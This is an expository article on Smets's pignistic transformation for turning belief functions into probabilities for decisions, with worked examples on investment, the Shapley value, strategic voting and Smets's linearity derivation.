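# The pignistic transformation: turning belief functions into probabilities for decisions, and where it fails

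## What a belief function is, and why a decision calls for more

The pignistic transformation is a rule for turning a belief function into an ordinary probability distribution, so that a person who has to act can calculate expected utilities. Philippe Smets, a researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, developed it in the late 1980s. Belief functions, which are older, measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. Unlike a probability distribution, a belief function can assign support to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. For example, if a witness saw one of two identical twins leave a building, the testimony strongly supports the claim that one of the twins left but doesn't indicate which.

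The theory grew out of statistics. In the 1960s Arthur Dempster wanted to draw probabilistic conclusions about unknown quantities without relying on a prior distribution. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) describes how a probability on one space becomes a pair of upper and lower probabilities on another when each point of the first space corresponds to a set of points in the second. Dempster also gave a rule for combining sources of information. Glenn Shafer began studying Dempster's articles as a doctoral student in 1971. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer recalls wanting to keep the word "probability" for objective chances and to build a separate theory of belief on Dempster's mathematics. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, made the idea widely known, but it covered only how to weigh evidence, not how to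 make decisions. Smets, who had written a doctoral thesis applying belief functions to medical diagnosis, was among those who then worked on decisions. He and Robert Kennes set out his version of the theory, the transferable belief model, in a 1994 article.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a frame of discernment, or frame for short: a list Ω of mutually exclusive possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A mass function m assigns a non-negative weight to each subset of the frame, with

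m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, summing over all A ⊆ Ω.

The mass m(A) supports the claim that the truth lies in A, but no more specific claim. A subset with positive mass is called a focal set. If every focal set has just one element, m is an ordinary probability distribution. If there is only one focal set, m represents only the information that the truth lies in that set.

Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates the theory with an investor who considers three economic scenarios, ω1, ω2 and ω3, and whose evidence yields the following masses:

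m({ω1}) = 0.4, m({ω1, ω2}) = 0.2, m({ω3}) = 0.1, m(Ω) = 0.3.

The evidence gives no mass to ω2 alone. It gives 0.2 to "ω1 or ω2" without favouring either, and the 0.3 on the whole frame is the part of the investor's belief that it leaves entirely uncommitted.

The belief in an event A is the total mass of the focal sets inside A. Its plausibility is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap A:

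Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

For ω1, only the focal set {ω1} lies inside the event, so the belief is 0.4. Three focal sets overlap it, and the plausibility is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9. The same sums for the other events give:

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| ω1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| ω2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ω3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ω1 or ω2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ω1 or ω3 | 0.5 | 1 |
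| ω2 or ω3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Plausibility is always one minus the belief in the opposite event, so the two functions contain the same information. Beliefs need not add up the way probabilities do. The beliefs in ω1 and ω2 sum to 0.4, while the belief in "ω1 or ω2" is 0.6, because the mass of 0.2 on the pair counts toward the belief in the pair but not toward the belief in either member. A belief of zero means a lack of specific support, which is different from disbelief. The belief in ω2 is zero, but half the mass is compatible with ω2.

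*Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000) uses a murder case to show how belief functions differ from the usual probability calculation. A witness whose reliability is 0.7 testifies that the killer is male. With even prior odds on the killer's sex, probability theory gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 for "male". Smets assigns "male" a belief of 0.7 and leaves the other 0.3 on the whole frame, since an unreliable witness provides no information about the killer's sex. The extra 0.15 in the probability comes from the prior, not the testimony. Smets would count it only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

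Complete ignorance has a simple form here. The vacuous mass function puts all the mass on the whole frame, m(Ω) = 1, so that every event short of the whole frame has belief 0 and every event except the impossible one has plausibility 1. Consider two dice. A player who knows that one of them is fair can give each face a mass of 1/6, and belief and plausibility then coincide, at 1/6 for a six and 1/2 for an even number. The other die may have any bias whatever. For that die the player can adopt the vacuous mass function, with belief 0 and plausibility 1 for a six, and the same pair of numbers for an even throw. Somebody who must state a single distribution for the next throw will probably choose 1/6 per face in both cases, and the difference in knowledge disappears from the numbers. (A Bayesian, who represents all belief by probabilities, can still keep the dice apart with a distribution over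 possible biases, but it makes no difference until there are several throws to learn from.)

Smets also argues that the vacuous function is the only correct one for total ignorance. Suppose three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry an unknown proposition, and exactly one proposition is true. By symmetry, each deserves the same belief, α. Smets also sees no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, so "A or B" deserves α as well. But A and B exclude each other, so the belief in "A or B" must be at least α + α, which requires α = 0. No probability distribution can meet all these conditions. The argument depends on the premise about "A or B", which a Bayesian will reject because two labels out of three are a better bet than one. Smets would not deny that they are a better bet, but his claim is about belief, and the separation of belief from betting is central to his theory.

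Evidence from separate sources comes together through Dempster's rule. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, states it in two steps for mass functions m1 and m2:

m∩(A) = Σ m1(B) m2(C), over all B and C with B ∩ C = A

m(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − m∩(∅)), for every non-empty A

The first step intersects each focal set of one source with each focal set of the other and assigns the product of their masses to the intersection. Products assigned to the empty set represent contradiction, so the second step discards them and rescales the rest. The rule requires the two bodies of evidence to be independent. If two independent witnesses with reliabilities 0.8 and 0.5 report the same event, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the belief in the event is 0.9. Shafer points out that George Hooper, an English bishop, published this special case in 1699.

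Conditioning on a fact is a special case of the rule, in which the second source puts all its mass on one set. Suppose the investor learns that ω1 is impossible. The 0.4 on {ω1} moves to the empty set, the 0.2 on {ω1, ω2} moves to {ω2}, the 0.1 stays on {ω3}, and the 0.3 on Ω moves to {ω2, ω3}. Dividing the last three masses by their total, 0.6, gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The transferable belief model is named after this movement of mass from a set to the part of it that is still possible. Smets usually omits the division and leaves the mass on the empty set as a measure of conflict in the evidence.

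### What the masses measure

After the book appeared, the psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky pressed Shafer to say what scale his degrees of belief belonged to. A Bayesian can explain a probability of 0.4 by comparison with an urn in which 40 per cent of the balls are red. Shafer published his answer in 1981, comparing degrees of belief to messages in a random code. A sender chooses code ci with probability pi and uses it to encode a message. The receiver sees the message and knows the probabilities, but does not know which code the sender chose. If the code is ci, the message means that the truth lies in the set Ai. The receiver therefore commits a share pi of belief to Ai and to nothing more specific. The mass m(A) is the total probability of the codes under which the message means A. Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence implies A, and Pl(A) is the probability that the evidence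 does not contradict A.

Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, works through an example that K. B. Laskey devised in 1987. A spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack, but may learn nothing. The spy reports in one of two codes, which have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the message is BANANA. The word means that the spy could not tell in the first code and that there will be no attack in the second. So "no attack" receives mass 2/3 and the whole frame receives 1/3. The belief in an attack is 0 and its plausibility is 1/3. The investor's masses can be interpreted the same way, using four codes with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, where the message carries no information in the last code.

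The receiver keeps the original code probabilities after seeing the message, which is not always justified. By Bayes' theorem, BANANA leaves the odds between the codes at 2 to 1 only if the spy was as likely to learn "no attack" as to learn nothing. Anyone with an opinion about those two likelihoods would normally revise the odds, so the random-code reading suits a receiver who has no such opinion.

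Belief can also be read as a lower bound on an unknown probability. The credal set of a belief function contains all probability distributions P with P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A. Dividing the mass of each focal set among its elements in every possible way generates this set. For the investor, the masses on single scenarios stay fixed, the 0.2 can be split between ω1 and ω2 in any proportion, and the 0.3 can be split among all three scenarios. If all the movable mass goes to ω1, the distribution over the three scenarios is (0.9, 0, 0.1); if it all goes to ω2, the distribution is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The lowest probability of any event in the credal set equals its belief, and the highest equals its plausibility. On this reading, ω1 has some true probability between 0.4 and 0.9.

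Shafer regards that as a separate theory with its own standard examples, which Peter Walley later developed under the name imprecise probabilities. The two theories give the same numbers until new information arrives. Smets (2013) shows how they then differ, using an example in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, a paper written around 1990. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random, each with probability 1/3, to guard one of three posts. The first soldier always goes to post 1 or post 2, the second may go to any post, and the third always goes to post 1. An attacker who knows all this has a belief of 1/3 that post 1 is occupied. The attacker then sees that post 2 is empty. By Dempster's rule, the first soldier's share of the mass moves to post 1, and the belief in post 1 rises to 2/3. Someone who treats belief as a bound must allow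 for the possibility that the first soldier would have gone to post 2 and the second to post 3. In that case, the guard is equally likely to be the second or the third soldier, and the probability of post 1 is only 1/2.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had already attacked the assumption behind Dempster's answer. He argued that seeing post 2 empty should count against the first soldier, who had fewer other places to go. Smets replies that there is no probability over how the soldiers choose their posts, so there is nothing to revise. He concedes that Levi is right if we assume such a probability, but says that assuming one adds information the attacker does not have.

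### From belief to choice

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. An act f leads to some outcome in each state ω, a utility u measures how desirable that outcome is, and the act's expected utility is the average over the states, each weighted by its probability:

EU(f) = Σ p(ω) u(f(ω)), over all ω in Ω

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person will choose as if by this rule if their preferences rank every pair of gambles consistently, are continuous, and do not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both options.

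The formula needs a number p(ω) for each state, but a belief function generally supplies an interval. Suppose the investor can choose one of two tickets, the first of which yields 1 unit of utility if ω2 occurs and the second 1 unit if ω3 occurs. The interval from belief to plausibility is 0 to 0.5 for ω2 and 0.1 to 0.4 for ω3. One interval lies inside the other, so neither ticket is clearly better. The credal set includes both (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which gives the ω2 ticket five times the expected utility of the ω3 ticket, and (0.6, 0, 0.4), which gives the ω2 ticket an expected utility of zero.

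The same trouble arises with richer acts. The lower expected utility of an act counts each focal set as its worst outcome, and the upper expected utility counts it as its best:

lower EU(f) = Σ m(A) × (lowest u(f(ω)) for ω in A)

upper EU(f) = Σ m(A) × (highest u(f(ω)) for ω in A)

Denœux applies both to four stocks. Stock f1, for example, has a lower value of 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 23 = 29.0.

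| Stock | Utility in ω1 | Utility in ω2 | Utility in ω3 | Lower EU | Upper EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| f2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
| f3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| f4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 |

A pessimist who goes by the lower values ranks f1 second, and an optimist who goes by the upper values ranks it last. Both rank f2 first, but f2 is not the best act under every distribution in the credal set. Under (0.6, 0, 0.4), f1 has an expected utility of 31.4 and f2 has 30.2. An investor can choose by adopting either attitude or a weighted average of the two, but the choice then depends on a degree of caution that does not come from the evidence. Other methods in Denœux's review leave some pairs of acts unranked, which reflects the limits of the evidence but is little help to an investor who must buy one stock today.

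Smets proposed using belief functions to represent beliefs and introducing a probability only when a choice has to be made. At what he called the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe"), a person holds beliefs as a belief function and revises them as evidence comes in. At the pignistic level (from *pignus*, a bet), the person acts and needs a probability distribution. For the term "pignistic", *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013; first presented in 1989) refers to a 1961 article by C. A. B. Smith on consistency in statistical decisions. The pignistic probability is obtained by dividing the mass of each focal set equally among its elements. Smets accepted the Bayesian argument that people should bet according to a probability because incoherent bettors can suffer losses, but he rejected the inference that their beliefs must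 therefore be a probability.

Smets grants that nobody can observe belief directly and that only decisions reveal it. Yet on his account, a decision reveals the pignistic probability, not the belief function it came from, and many belief functions lead to the same pignistic probability. For example, equal division gives 1/6 per face for both the fair die and the die of unknown bias. A single set of bets therefore cannot show which belief function a person holds, so Smets looks at how the person's bets change when the list of possibilities changes.

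## How the pignistic transformation divides the mass

To compute the pignistic probability, written BetP, take each focal set in turn, divide its mass by the number of its elements, and credit every element with one share. An element's probability is the total of its shares. For the investor's four focal sets, the division looks like this:

| Focal set | Mass | Share of ω1 | Share of ω2 | Share of ω3 |
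|---|---|---|---|---|
| {ω1} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| {ω1, ω2} | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| {ω3} | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ω | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BetP | | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In symbols, with |A| for the number of elements in A:

BetP(ω) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all A that contain ω

The probability of an event is the sum over its elements. An equivalent formula gives it directly, by counting what proportion of each focal set lies inside the event:

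BetP(A) = Σ m(B) × |A ∩ B| / |B|, over all non-empty B ⊆ Ω

The event "ω2 or ω3" contains half of {ω1, ω2}, all of {ω3} and two thirds of Ω, so its probability is 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.4.

The investor who could not choose between a ticket on ω2 and a ticket on ω3 can now compare them, and both have an expected utility of 0.2. Half of the probability of ω3 comes from evidence that points to ω3 alone, while all of the probability of ω2 comes from mass that the rule has divided.

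The formulas need a correction when the empty set has mass, as it often does in Smets's version of the theory. The empty set has no elements to receive a share, so the shares add up to only 1 − m(∅), and dividing each of them by that amount restores a total of one:

BetP(ω) = Σ m(A) / |A| ÷ (1 − m(∅)), over all A that contain ω

Suppose again that the investor learns that ω1 is impossible and leaves the resulting 0.4 on the empty set. The other masses are 0.2 on {ω2}, 0.1 on {ω3} and 0.3 on {ω2, ω3}. Splitting the last mass equally gives 0.35 for ω2 and 0.25 for ω3, and dividing by 1 − m(∅) = 0.6 gives probabilities of about 0.58 and 0.42. These probabilities don't show how much the evidence conflicted. Evidence with 0.9 of its mass on the empty set can lead to the same bets as evidence with none there, and if m(∅) = 1 the pignistic probability is undefined.

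Smets credits Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, and separately P. M. Williams, with proposing equal division of the mass on intuitive grounds in 1982, before the rule had its present name. Smets called it the "generalized insufficient reason principle", after the old principle that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The pignistic rule applies that principle separately within each focal set, where by definition the evidence favours no element over another, rather than to the whole list of possibilities. Smets's own contribution was to argue from combined bets that only equal shares are coherent.

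### Expected utility with divided mass

The investor can then use BetP to compute an ordinary expected utility for each of Denœux's four stocks. For stock f1, it is 0.6 × 37 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.2 × 23 = 31.8.

| Stock | Utilities in ω1, ω2, ω3 | Lower EU | Pignistic EU | Upper EU | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 37, 25, 23 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 28.3 |
| f2 | 49, 70, 2 | 30.2 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 40.3 |
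| f3 | 4, 96, 1 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 49.7 | 33.7 |
| f4 | 22, 76, 25 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 49.3 | 41.0 |

The pignistic order is f2, f4, f1, f3, with f2 first as it was for both the pessimist and the optimist.

Denœux rearranges the sum to show where the pignistic criterion stands among the others. Instead of finding the probability of each state first, one can go through the focal sets and take the average utility inside each:

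EU(f) = Σ m(A) × (average of u(f(ω)) for ω in A)

For f1 this gives 0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 31 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 28.3 = 31.8, as before. The formula is the same as for lower and upper expected utility, except that it uses the average value in each focal set instead of the lowest or highest.

When the mass function is vacuous, its only focal set is the whole frame, and the criterion reduces to the plain average in the last column. Ranking acts by that average is Laplace's rule for decisions under complete ignorance, which treats all states as equally probable. An investor with no evidence would therefore buy f4, at 41.0 against 40.3 for f2. The evidence reverses the choice mainly because it raises the probability of ω1 from 1/3 to 0.6, and f2 yields 49 under ω1 while f4 yields 22.

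Averaging inside focal sets makes a substantive assumption about how to value a prospect under ignorance. Denœux and Shenoy (2019) spell it out in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, using a scale on which the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Under this assumption, someone who knows only that the outcome will come from a certain set must be indifferent between that prospect and a lottery on the best outcome, with a probability of winning equal to the average utility in the set. A cautious person might prefer the lottery because its odds are known.

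Denœux and Shenoy also report a case in which the criterion prefers an act that another act dominates, meaning the other is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This happens because their theory assigns mass to sets of outcomes rather than sets of states. Suppose there are three possible states and nothing is known about which is true. Act g yields utilities of 0, 10 and 10, and act h yields 0, 9 and 10, so g dominates h. The possible outcomes of g are 0 and 10, which average 5, while those of h are 0, 9 and 10, which average 6.3. Dividing the mass among outcomes thus favours the worse act. Dividing it among states gives 6.7 for g and 6.3 for h. In general, an act can't have a lower expected utility than one it dominates when the same distribution over states is used for both. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore apply it to the states.

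Even so, a principle proposed by the decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray, which Denœux discusses, would exclude the pignistic criterion. Suppose a person knows only which set an outcome will come from. Jaffray held that one set is at least as good as another if its worst member is at least as good as the other's worst and its best at least as good as the other's best. The sets {0, 10} and {0, 9, 10} then have equal value, and the 9 makes no difference. Jaffray's reason is that one can always imagine states in which the act with the better extremes dominates. Here each act can be made to dominate the other, since (0, 10, 10) dominates (0, 9, 10), which dominates (0, 0, 10). The argument is stronger when outcomes are all the person has to go on than when, as Smets assumes, the person has already settled on a list of states and knows what each act yields in each.

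### Why BetP lies between belief and plausibility

The event formula contains a short proof that BetP respects the evidence. The fraction |A ∩ B| / |B| equals 1 if the focal set B lies inside A, equals 0 if B and A don't overlap, and lies strictly between 0 and 1 otherwise. If we count only the focal sets inside A, we leave out some non-negative terms and get Bel(A). If we replace the fraction by 1 for every focal set that overlaps A, we raise some terms and get Pl(A). So, provided the empty set has no mass,

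Bel(A) ≤ BetP(A) ≤ Pl(A), for every event A.

The event "ω2 or ω3" has belief 0.1, pignistic probability 0.4 and plausibility 0.6. Because BetP lies between belief and plausibility for every event, it belongs to the credal set. The pignistic expected utility of an act also falls between its lower and upper expected utilities, as it does for all four stocks. This guarantee is modest when evidence is weak. Under the vacuous mass function, the credal set contains every distribution on the frame, so any other way of dividing the mass would also produce a distribution in the set.

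### The Shapley value

The same formula has a separate history in the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint gain. A game of this kind assigns to each coalition A of players the amount v(A) that its members can secure by themselves. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed that players imagine themselves arriving one at a time in random order. Each receives whatever the arrival adds to the amount secured so far, and the player's Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all the orders. With n players, the value for player i is

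Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × (v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)), over all coalitions A without i,

where t is the number of players in A. The factor in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of A arrive before i.

Now let the three scenarios be the players and let belief be the amount secured. If ω1 arrives first, it contributes Bel({ω1}) = 0.4. If ω2 follows, belief in the pair is 0.6, so ω2 contributes 0.2, and ω3 contributes the remaining 0.4. The other five orders work the same way:

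| Order of arrival | ω1 | ω2 | ω3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω1, ω2, ω3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ω1, ω3, ω2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ω2, ω1, ω3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ω2, ω3, ω1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ω3, ω1, ω2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ω3, ω2, ω1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The averages are the pignistic probabilities because the mass of a focal set counts toward belief only once its last member arrives, and that member receives all of it. In a random order each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives an equal share. Smets notes that the transformation yields the same probabilities from plausibility as from belief. In the table, using plausibility only assigns each row to the reverse order of arrival.

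*Shapley and Banzhaf values as probability transformations* (Miranda and Montes, 2018) lists the four properties that single out the Shapley value. The values add up to the total gain; players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal values; a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives nothing; and the value of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their values. All four carry over to belief functions. For example, a possibility that belongs to no focal set has a pignistic probability of zero.

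How much this supports the pignistic rule depends on the second property. In a game, the property is a fairness principle that gives equal payoffs to players who contribute equally. Applied to possibilities, it requires equal betting odds whenever the evidence bears on two possibilities in the same way. This is the principle of insufficient reason again, so game theory provides no independent argument for it.

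### In what sense BetP is a centre

Miranda and Montes explain that BetP is the average of the corners of the credal set when each corner counts once for every order that produces it. A corner is a distribution in the set that isn't a mixture of two others, and each row of the table of orders is one. Writers often describe BetP as the set's centre of gravity, which is correct only with this weighting. The investor's six orders yield only four different corners, because (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) each appear twice. If each corner counts once, the average is (0.575, 0.175, 0.25) instead of BetP's (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The two averages agree if every order produces a different corner, as Montes points out in *Coalitional game theory VS Imprecise probabilities*.

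Neither average has to be the centre of volume, the point at which a uniform sheet or solid in the shape of the credal set would balance. With three scenarios, a distribution is a point in a plane, since two probabilities fix the third. The investor's credal set is a trapezoid in that plane, and its balancing point is about (0.586, 0.186, 0.229). Averaging over a uniform probability on the credal set therefore gives about 0.586 for ω1. The differences are small here, but they show that BetP doesn't follow from treating all the distributions in the set as equally likely.

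Belief functions also guarantee that the Shapley value lies in the credal set. Montes notes that it can fall outside the set for some more general systems of lower probabilities, which don't correspond to any non-negative mass function.

### Bets on sets and overlapping hypotheses

Sometimes a set is the most useful answer, as when a doctor names two possible diseases instead of guessing at one, or an image classifier returns two labels. Comparing the pignistic probabilities of sets doesn't help with the choice, because adding an element never lowers the total. The investor's BetP is 0.6 for ω1, 0.8 for "ω1 or ω2" and 1 for the whole frame, so the least informative answer always gets the highest total. Burger and Caplier (2009), in *A Generalization of the Pignistic Transform for Partial Bet*, trace the problem to the extension that Smets proposed for bets on several hypotheses. Their alternative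 normalizes the belief in overly large focal sets differently before redistributing it, which makes sets of different sizes comparable. Another option is to compare expected utilities, if the person can say how much less a correct but vague answer is worth than a precise one.

A different extension drops the assumption that the possibilities exclude one another. Dezert, Smarandache and Daniel, in *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation*, have in mind vague categories that can't be separated cleanly, so that a case may belong to two of them at once. They measure the size of a proposition by the number of regions it occupies in a Venn diagram. If C(X) is that number, the generalized transformation is

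P(A) = Σ m(X) × C(A ∩ X) / C(X), over all propositions X with positive mass.

If θ1 and θ2 may overlap and θ3 excludes both, the Venn diagram of the three hypotheses has four regions: θ1 only, θ2 only, both together, and θ3. When all the mass is on the whole diagram, each region gets 1/4, so θ1 and θ2 each have probability 1/2 and θ3 has 1/4. These probabilities add up to more than one because θ1 and θ2 share a region. When no hypotheses overlap, each occupies one region and the formula becomes the ordinary pignistic transformation.

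The generalized rule is in effect the ordinary rule with the regions as its elements. Allowing θ1 and θ2 to overlap lowers the probability of θ3 from 1/3 to 1/4, even though there is no new evidence against θ3. This is one example of how BetP depends on the way one lists the possibilities.

### Voters with an uncertain poll

*An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) uses the transformation to model voters who may abandon their favourite candidate to stop a worse one from winning. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. The possibilities are the combinations of vote totals the candidates may receive. Since a poll reaches only some voters, and some of those are undecided, the model represents its result as a mass function over sets of these combinations. For each combination, changing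 a vote has a utility of 1 if it produces a winner the voter likes better, −1 if it produces a worse one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Voters who follow the pignistic criterion change their vote if the expected utility of doing so is positive.

One example has three voters and candidates a, b and c. Voter 1 has mass 0.5 on voting for a and mass 0.5 on "a or b". Voter 2 plans to vote for b and voter 3 for c. The vote totals for a, b and c therefore have mass 0.5 on (1, 1, 1) and mass 0.5 on "(1, 1, 1) or (0, 2, 1)". Voter 2 likes b best and a least, and considers switching to c, which would elect c in either case. The switch is a gain for voter 2 if the totals would have been (1, 1, 1), because a would have won the tie, and a loss if they would have been (0, 2, 1), because b would have won.

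Equal division gives (1, 1, 1) a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the expected utility of switching is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and voter 2 switches. The lower expected utility is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is just enough for a pessimist to switch under the rule that Surugue and Destercke use. If voter 1 is more hesitant, with a mass of 0.6 on "a or b", the pignistic expected utility of switching is 0.4, so a voter who relies on it still switches. The lower expected utility drops to −0.2, so a pessimist stays with b.

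The model also covers voters who keep revising their votes as others revise theirs. Surugue and Destercke prove that pessimistic voters eventually reach a point where nobody wants to change, provided that their mass functions surround the current totals in a regular way and give less mass to more distant totals. They state that the process may never settle for pignistic voters, and give an example with ten voters and four candidates in which two voters switch back and forth. The example fails at its first step, where the totals are (2, 2, 3, 3) and voter 8, who ranks the candidates d, b, a, c, is supposed to gain by moving from d to a. The calculation considers nine possible totals and counts (2, 3, 3, 3) as both a gain and a loss. It is a loss, because b would have won the tie and voter 8 prefers b to a. That leaves three gains and three losses, so the move has an expected utility of zero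 and voter 8 has no reason to make it. Pignistic voters may still be able to cycle, but this example doesn't show that they can.

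## The argument from bets and expected utility

Equal division is one of many ways to turn a mass function into a probability. Smets defended it with an argument about how bets combine. Suppose a random device will decide which of two belief states applies to a bet. Smets argued that a person should get the same odds whether they merge the two belief states and then calculate the odds, or calculate the odds for each state and then average them. Together with a few other premises, this requirement leads to equal division.

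### Two friends and a coin

Smets illustrates the requirement with a host who has to buy a drink. Two friends, G and J, will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit tonight. The host can buy only one drink, and has some beliefs about whether each friend would ask for coke, wine or beer. Smets gives no numbers, so suppose the masses are as follows:

| Focal set | If G comes | If J comes | For the visitor, whoever it is |
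|---|---|---|---|
| {coke} | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| {wine, beer} | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| {beer} | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| {coke, wine, beer} | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last column is the average of the other two, since each friend has an even chance of coming.

The host can find the odds by transforming the beliefs about each friend separately. Equal division gives probabilities for coke, wine and beer of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) if G comes and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) if J comes, which average to (0.3, 0.25, 0.45). The host can also transform the last column directly. Coke then gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, wine gets 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, and beer gets 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.45, the same probabilities as before.

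Smets requires the two calculations to agree for every pair of belief states and every bias of the coin. If T is the transformation and α is the chance that the coin selects the first state, the requirement is

T(α m1 + (1 − α) m2) = α T(m1) + (1 − α) T(m2).

Smets adopts this property, linearity, as an axiom in the article on the host because the agreement seems reasonable. In his 1989 paper, he derives it from more basic premises.

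### The derivation of 1989

Smets introduces masses only at the end of his 1989 derivation. He starts with what he calls a credibility function, which can be any numerical measure of belief that never decreases when an event is enlarged. Belief functions and ordinary probabilities are both examples.

The derivation then introduces the random device, which selects the first belief state with probability α and the second with probability 1 − α. The two states may concern different questions if the questions have the same number of possible answers. For example, a coin toss could lead to a bet on the visitor's drink if it lands heads and a bet on a race between three horses if it lands tails. The person pairs each drink with a horse, and a ticket on "coke, first horse" pays if the coin lands heads and the visitor wants coke, or if it lands tails and the first horse wins.

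Smets assumes that the credibility of such a combined event depends only on the credibilities x and y of its two components, so it can be written as F(x, y). The reason is that someone who cares only about coke could treat wine and beer as a single alternative, and this shouldn't change how credible coke is. Smets also assumes that F is continuous and increases with each of x and y, and that F(x, x) = x because choosing at random between two identical states changes nothing.

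To find the form of F, Smets considers four belief states and three independent uses of the device. One use selects between states 1 and 2, another between states 3 and 4, and the remaining one between the two results. Alternatively, the person could pair state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. Under both arrangements, state 1 is selected with probability α², states 2 and 3 with probability α(1 − α) each, and state 4 with probability (1 − α)². The arrangement therefore can't matter, and if x, y, u and v are the credibilities of an event in the four states,

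F(F(x, y), F(u, v)) = F(F(x, u), F(y, v)).

The mathematician János Aczél had already solved this equation. Under Smets's assumptions, F must be a weighted average, though possibly on a distorted scale. For example, F could square the two credibilities, average the squares and take the square root. With a fair coin, credibilities of 0 and 1 would then combine to about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

The next premise concerns bets and rules out the distortion. Once the coin has selected the first state, the person bets with the probability that belongs to that state, and likewise for the second. By the ordinary law of total probability, the betting probability before the toss is

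P12 = α P1 + (1 − α) P2.

Smets applies this formula to the special case in which the two belief states are probabilities. Belief and betting probability are then equal, so the combined credibility must also be αx + (1 − α)y. Since F is the same function in every case, all credibilities combine in this way. Beliefs and betting probabilities therefore both mix in proportion to the chances, so the transformation from one to the other is linear.

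Smets's conclusion that the derivation works for any credibility function, including those of possibility theory, is too broad. In possibility theory, one of any two focal sets must contain the other. If a coin decides between a visitor who certainly wants coke and one who certainly wants beer, the mixture has the focal sets {coke} and {beer}, and neither contains the other. Possibility theory can't represent that mixture, so someone who wants all beliefs to take its form can't accept the premises about the coin. Belief functions don't have this problem, because a mixture of mass functions is always a mass function.

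### From linearity to equal shares

Smets needs several more premises to get from linearity to a formula:

- The betting probability depends only on the credibilities, not on anything else the person knows about the possibilities.
- Anonymity: if the possibilities exchange names, their probabilities are exchanged in the same way.
- An impossible element has a probability of zero.
- If the belief function is already a probability, the transformation leaves it unchanged.

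The original proof writes each betting probability as a weighted sum of credibilities and solves for the weights, which turn out to be those of the Shapley value. For belief functions, masses provide a shorter route. Any mass function is a mixture of simple ones that each put all their mass on a single set. For example, the investor's masses are the same as those of a person who will learn "ω1" with probability 0.4, "ω1 or ω2" with probability 0.2, "ω3" with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.3. By linearity,

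T(m) = Σ m(A) T(A), over all focal sets A,

where T(A) is the betting probability of someone who knows only that the truth lies in A. So a linear rule needs to settle only how to bet in these simple cases.

When all the mass is on {ω1, ω2}, scenario ω3 is impossible and gets probability zero. Swapping the names of ω1 and ω2 leaves the mass function unchanged, so their probabilities must be equal, at 1/2 each. The same reasoning gives each scenario 1/3 when all the mass is on Ω. When it is all on {ω1}, ω1 gets probability 1. Weighting these probabilities by the four masses gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the investor's pignistic probability. In general, a focal set A must contribute m(A)/|A| to the probability of each of its elements.

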